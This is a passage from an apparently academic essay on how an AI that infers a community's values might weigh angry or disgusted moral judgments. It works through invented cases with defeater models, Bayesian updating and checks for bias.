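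These instructions would probably protect Ruth's verdict, since most people think workers should get paid. They are less likely to protect Tom's, because people disagree so much about whether the kiss is wrong. This difference depends on how widely people share each verdict, not on whether anger is more reliable than disgust. In 1958, when hardly any Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people, a rule that relied only on what most Americans believed would have protected the wrong intuition.

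Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether a language model could bring a calm and informed voice to arguments about justice, since it has no class, race or childhood of its own and loses nothing when taxes rise. He cautions that a model has never been hungry or humiliated, and that its training reflects decisions made by companies and raters. He adds that it may seem calm and wise only because its training rewarded cautious language that acknowledges every side and recommends compromise.

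That kind of calm could mislead someone who asks about the dishwasher. A model might say that employment disputes are often complicated and that both parties deserve a hearing. That would be good advice if nobody had yet asked the owner for his side. But if he has already admitted keeping the money, the model would be making the same mistake as the customer and would sound just as reasonable.

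## Rules for weighing emotional judgments

An AI working out what the people of Tom's town value would start from thousands of judgments, many of them made in anger or disgust. It could exclude every judgment made in agitation, or reduce the weight of such judgments by a fixed amount. It could admit each judgment unless it finds a defeater, such as a feeling of doubt. Or it could admit them all and rely on reflection to separate the sound ones from the unsound.

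### What each rule needs to know

Excluding agitated judgments requires the least information, since the AI only has to know how someone felt at the time. But the rule drops the dishwasher's complaint and keeps Tom's verdict at breakfast. It also drops groups of individually weak judgments, which Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out can sometimes outweigh one that looks much more secure. If eleven kitchen workers each have an angry, half-formed sense that the owner cheats people, the rule discards all eleven judgments before anyone can compare them.

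A fixed discount keeps emotional judgments but gives each one less weight, for example half that of a calm one. To choose the discount, the AI would have to know how often agitated judgments are right compared with calm ones, and no experiment has measured that. Even a correct average would suit few cases. Ruth and Tom were both upset, so halving the weight of both verdicts leaves their relative weight unchanged. Enough emotional judgments can also outweigh the calm ones despite any such discount. If 900 people condemn the kiss in disgust and 100 calmly defend it, the condemnation still wins by 450 to 100.

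Looking for defeaters assesses each judgment separately, so it can distinguish Ruth's case from Tom's. But the AI has to know which signs accompany mistaken emotions more often than sound ones, and these signs may vary from person to person. The rule fails when a mistaken emotion has no such sign, or when the signs mostly accompany sound emotions.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt prefer to admit every judgment that somebody is at least slightly committed to. This rule requires the most information, because the AI must record how each judgment arose and consider the arguments on every side. It also needs time to do both. If the record is missing or time runs out, Tom's theory of unnatural acts may survive because nobody traced it back to his disgust. Even after admitting an angry judgment, the AI still has to decide how much the anger should count, so it needs something like a list of defeaters anyway.

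### Hutton's models

Hutton first puts numbers on his comparison with poor night vision. Two women, Amina and Saira, have equally accurate eyesight. By day 99% of what they seem to see is really there, but at night only 50% is. Each has 500 visual experiences by day and 500 at night. Amina believes all 1,000, and 745 of her beliefs (74.5%) are true. Saira withholds judgment at night, so she forms only 500 beliefs, but 495 of them (99%) are true.

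He then supposes that Amina has 1,000 ethical emotions, 800 fitting and 200 not. If she believed them all, she would be right 80% of the time. But 160 of the unfitting emotions and 40 of the fitting ones come with a negative metaemotion, a bad feeling about the emotion, such as embarrassment at getting indignant. If she withholds judgment whenever she has a negative metaemotion, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so she is right 95% of the time.

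Feelings of doubt further improve Amina's accuracy. They also accompany 200 of her emotions, 160 of them unfitting, and mostly overlap with the metaemotions. She now withholds judgment on 192 of the 200 unfitting emotions and 48 of the 800 fitting ones. That leaves 752 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so 98.9% of her remaining beliefs are true.

The table adds two variations in which the signs are less helpful. All the numbers are illustrations, and none comes from measuring real people.

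| Signs she heeds | Share of fitting emotions with a sign | Share of unfitting emotions with a sign | True beliefs | False beliefs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Negative metaemotions (Hutton) | 5% | 80% | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Metaemotions and doubt (Hutton) | 6% | 96% | 752 | 8 | 98.9% |
| Signs unrelated to fittingness | 20% | 20% | 640 | 160 | 80% |
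| Shame at justified anger | 40% | 20% | 480 | 160 | 75% |

The improvement to 95% requires Amina to be more perceptive about her emotions than Hutton suggests. Hutton says that her metaemotions are no more reliable than her other emotions, because both are right four times out of five. But only one in five of her other emotions is unfitting, so for 80% of her metaemotions to accompany unfitting emotions, she must be 16 times as likely to feel embarrassed by an unfitting emotion as by a fitting one. Some people may be that perceptive about themselves, but it is a lot to assume.

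The increase to 98.9% also depends on doubt catching 32 of the 40 mistakes that embarrassment missed. If Amina's upbringing made her both unembarrassed and certain about the same things, doubt might catch only 8 of the 40, and her reliability would be about 96%.

### Moods, conflicts and other people

Hutton lists three more defeaters. One is a mood that makes no sense to the person in it. Lixin, a backpacker, feels ill at ease because people have mugged him, tricked him and been rude to him. His mood makes sense and may even help him, since he has reason to be suspicious of strangers there. By contrast, someone irritated by a neighbour's lawnmower is more likely to become indignant, even though nobody nearby is behaving worse than usual. She would do well to wait a day before trusting any judgment she makes while irritable.

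Another defeater is a conflict with what the person already believes. She may be indignant at one act while thinking a similar act was fine, or she may suspect she is biased against the other person's group. Checking for such conflicts helps only if her existing beliefs are fairly accurate.

The last is other people's reactions. A friend may look puzzled by your anger, or feel none herself. Hutton supposes that when an emotion is unfitting, you and she each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a sign of it. The chance that you both miss it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so at least one of you will notice 99.75% of the time. If she grew up in the same town and misses exactly what you miss, the chance stays at 95%.

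### When the signs mislead

Suppose a sign accompanies 20% of Amina's fitting emotions and 20% of her unfitting ones. If she disregards the emotions it accompanies, she loses 160 true beliefs and avoids 40 false ones. She ends up with fewer beliefs, and 80% of them are still true.

Now suppose her parents scolded her whenever she stood up for herself, so she is most ashamed of her anger when it is justified. If shame accompanies 40% of her fitting emotions and 20% of her unfitting ones, she keeps 480 true beliefs and 160 false ones, and her reliability falls to 75%, which is lower than if she had ignored the shame.

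If a proportion *r* of emotions are fitting, and the sign accompanies a proportion *a* of the fitting ones and *b* of the unfitting ones, the proportion of true beliefs among those without the sign is *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)]. This is higher than *r* only when *b* is higher than *a*. An AI could estimate *a* and *b* from cases that later facts settled. For example, if some of Ruth's angriest accusations turned out to rest on a misunderstanding, it could check whether those were the ones that had embarrassed her. But such cases only test whether a sign detects factual mistakes. It is harder to find out whether it also detects moral mistakes, because people may not agree on what those were.

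Some philosophers also doubt that a record of unreliability always counts against an emotion. Magalotti (2024), in *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat*, describes Helena, who knows she is a hothead and gets angry at a bus driver for arriving two minutes late in a snowstorm. She has also often noticed her university department treating men better than women, though she couldn't turn these observations into an argument. When the department promotes Felix over Joan, who has done better work, Helena is furious, and she wouldn't be if she hadn't noticed the earlier cases. Magalotti thinks Helena may still treat this anger as a reason to believe that Joan was wronged.

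Her explanation depends on what emotions are. If they are like perceptions, learning that your anger is unreliable is like learning that a red light is shining on a wall. You can no longer infer much about the wall's colour from how it looks. But if anger is a conclusion from reasons, Helena is more like a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel and then realises that lack of oxygen may have muddled her thinking. She has reason to worry about her calculation, but the fuel gauge readings still support the same conclusion.

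Magalotti's example is persuasive partly because we know what Helena's anger is responding to. Helena can't easily tell that anger apart from her anger at the bus driver, but an AI that had read the department's records might be able to, by checking whether she would have been as angry if the department had treated men and women alike. So when a judgment has a defeater, it is often better to investigate the judgment than to delete it.

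### An emotion as a piece of evidence

Hutton's rule tells a person either to believe an emotion or to withhold judgment. An AI could instead ask how much the emotion should change its confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(emotion if wrong) / P(emotion if not wrong)

The prior odds are the AI's odds that the act was wrong before it takes the emotion into account, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. Suppose the AI starts with a 30% probability that the owner acted wrongly, which is odds of 3 to 7. It thinks there is a 60% chance that Ruth would be this angry if he had acted wrongly and a 30% chance if he hadn't. Her anger is twice as likely if he did wrong, so the odds double to 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how an emotion can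 be evidence that an act was wrong and still leave that verdict more likely false than true.

The weight of an emotional judgment depends on the ratio between the probability of the feeling if the act is wrong and its probability if the act isn't, not on how strong the feeling is. If Tom would be just as disgusted by two men kissing whether or not it was wrong, the ratio is 1 and his disgust changes nothing. If Helena would be angry with probability 0.95 when an act is wrong and 0.8 when it isn't, her anger raises a 30% probability of wrongness to only about 34%. A fixed discount treats Tom, Ruth and Helena alike because it in effect gives everyone's emotions the same ratio.

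If Ruth didn't get angry, that would also be evidence. By her original figures, she would stay calm with probability 0.4 if the owner had done wrong and 0.7 if he hadn't, so her calm would lower the probability that he had done wrong from 30% to about 20%.

The AI has to estimate both probabilities given what it already knows. If it has already counted the unpaid month against the owner, it shouldn't count it again because the same month made Ruth angry. It also has to be clear which question it is asking. Suppose it wants to know whether Ruth cares about workers getting paid, and again starts from 30%. It thinks she would be this angry with probability 0.6 if she cared and 0.05 if she didn't. Her anger then raises the probability that she cares to about 84%, compared with 46% for the verdict on the owner.

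### Ten people who learned from one source

If ten people are as angry as Ruth and the AI treats each reaction as independent, it will double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024 and raising the probability from 30% to more than 99%. The calculation would be the same for ten people disgusted by the kiss if the AI gave their disgust the same ratio.

But suppose all ten learned their disgust from the same preacher and would all react the same way. The AI could then predict the other nine reactions from the first, so all ten together still raise the probability to only about 46%. The AI should ask how reliable the preacher was.

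Most groups fall somewhere in between. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate estimates whose errors have correlation *ρ* with one another are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth about 1.8, and even a million are worth less than 2. Emotional reactions aren't numerical estimates, but if we apply the formula loosely to the example, ten such people would raise the probability to about 60%, not 99%.

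People's judgments can have a common source in what they have heard as well as in how they learned to react. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines experts whose opinions depend on shared information. If ten neighbours read the same post about the owner, that post is their only evidence that he kept the money, but each may have a separate reason for thinking that keeping it would be wrong.

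The AI has to find out where reactions came from before it adds them up. It could check whether people who had little contact with the suspected source react the same way. If workers in several countries, with different religions and politics, all resent unpaid work, their agreement counts for much more than agreement within one congregation. Ten answers from the same language model share a source, just as the answers of ten people who follow one preacher do, so their agreement also counts for less.

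### Four checks

The AI will rarely have the numbers these calculations need, but it can use four simpler checks to see whether a judgment depends on something the person would reject as a reason. It can present the same case with a target from a different group, remove any incidental cause of the emotion, ask again when the person is calm, and ask the people affected.

**Changing the group.** Doan, Miller and Loehr (2015), in *Americans support partnership benefits for same-sex couples*, ran almost exactly the check we would want for the kiss. They gave a national sample of Americans a story about an unmarried couple, changing only the names to show whether the couple was straight, gay or lesbian. Heterosexual respondents supported benefits such as inheritance rights about equally for all three couples, but approved less of the same-sex couples showing affection in public. ATTN:'s *Straight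 People Are Evidently Down with Gay Marriage, But Not Gay PDA* (2014) reports 95% approval of kissing in public for straight couples and 55% for gay men.

The experiment compared different people, so it can't show whether Tom would change his answer. An AI could ask him about a man and a woman in March and about two men in June, because he might make his answers match if it asked both questions together. If his answer changed, he would need to explain why the couple's sex matters, though the change wouldn't prove that he was wrong.

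In the wage case, the AI could replace the restaurant owner with a charity Ruth supports, or the dishwasher with a rude young man from a rich family. If she still thinks the employer should pay, her verdict doesn't depend on which party she likes. If she excuses the charity, she may have been reacting to restaurant owners more than to unpaid work.

**Removing the incidental cause.** The AI could ask Tom about the kiss when there are no bins nearby, and ask Ruth about the wages after she has paid her parking fine. Tom's answer probably won't change, since unrelated disgust has little or no effect on moral judgment on average. Ruth may ask for a smaller penalty but still say that the owner did wrong. This check is easy and nobody should object to it, but it will rarely settle a dispute like this one.

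Tom and Ruth both repeat their verdicts when asked again once calm, so this check doesn't distinguish them either, though Ruth may soften the penalty. The AI should keep both answers and record what changed in between, so that it can tell a correction from a loss of interest.

One rule is to ask the people affected. The dishwasher can say what a month without pay was like, and the owner can say whether he had a reason. The two men can say how hiding their affection would affect them. If Tom assumed they were trying to provoke people, he might learn that they weren't thinking about him.

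The answers need interpreting, however. Doan and colleagues found that gay and lesbian people sometimes approved less of public affection, such as kissing and holding hands, by the same-sex couples than by the straight one. They showed no such difference about the partners telling people they were a couple. The researchers suspect that the respondents were worried about harassment and violence. An AI that only counted approval might conclude that they shared Tom's verdict, so it should ask whether they would still disapprove if nobody were going to bother the couple. Similarly, if the dishwasher says he doesn't mind waiting for his pay, the AI should find out whether he would say so if he couldn't lose his job.

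The four checks give more reason to doubt Tom's verdict than Ruth's. His verdict probably depends on the couple's sex, and the people it concerns can explain how it hurts them. Ruth's verdict probably passes all four, though her demand that the owner lose his restaurant may not. These are predictions about two imaginary people, and a real Ruth could fail the first check badly.

### Choosing the checks

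Tom could object that whoever chose these checks had already decided against him. Changing the couple's sex reveals a mistake only if sex makes no moral difference, and he thinks it does. Asking the two men how they feel assumes that their wishes matter more than tradition or God's commands. A defender of caste would choose different checks, such as asking a priest whether an act pollutes. The kiss also affects Tom, in a sense, because it disgusts him, so deciding whom to ask requires a moral judgment too.

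Tom is right that choosing these checks takes a moral stand. So would using none, because the outcome would depend on how many people happened to feel disgust. But the checks assume much less than a verdict on the kiss does, and Tom already accepts most of what they assume. When a referee penalises his team for a tackle, he asks whether the other side would have got away with it. When the council closes his road without asking the residents, he thinks it should have asked. The checks apply the same standards to his verdict on the kiss. He can still keep that verdict if he gives a reason for treating the couples differently and is willing to apply that reason elsewhere.

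The AI can reduce the remaining bias by choosing the checks before it sees which verdicts they support, and by applying them even to judgments its designers like. It should also be ready to revise the checks, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt would require of any filter. For example, if asking people again once they were calm kept removing complaints that later proved sound, the AI should rely less on that check.

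This reply won't work on everyone. Tom might consistently hold that fairness between groups applies to football and roads but has nothing to do with sex. The AI could then no longer appeal to standards he accepts. If it still gave his disgust little weight as evidence of wrongdoing, it would be relying on moral views that other people hold and he rejects, and its designers should admit that.
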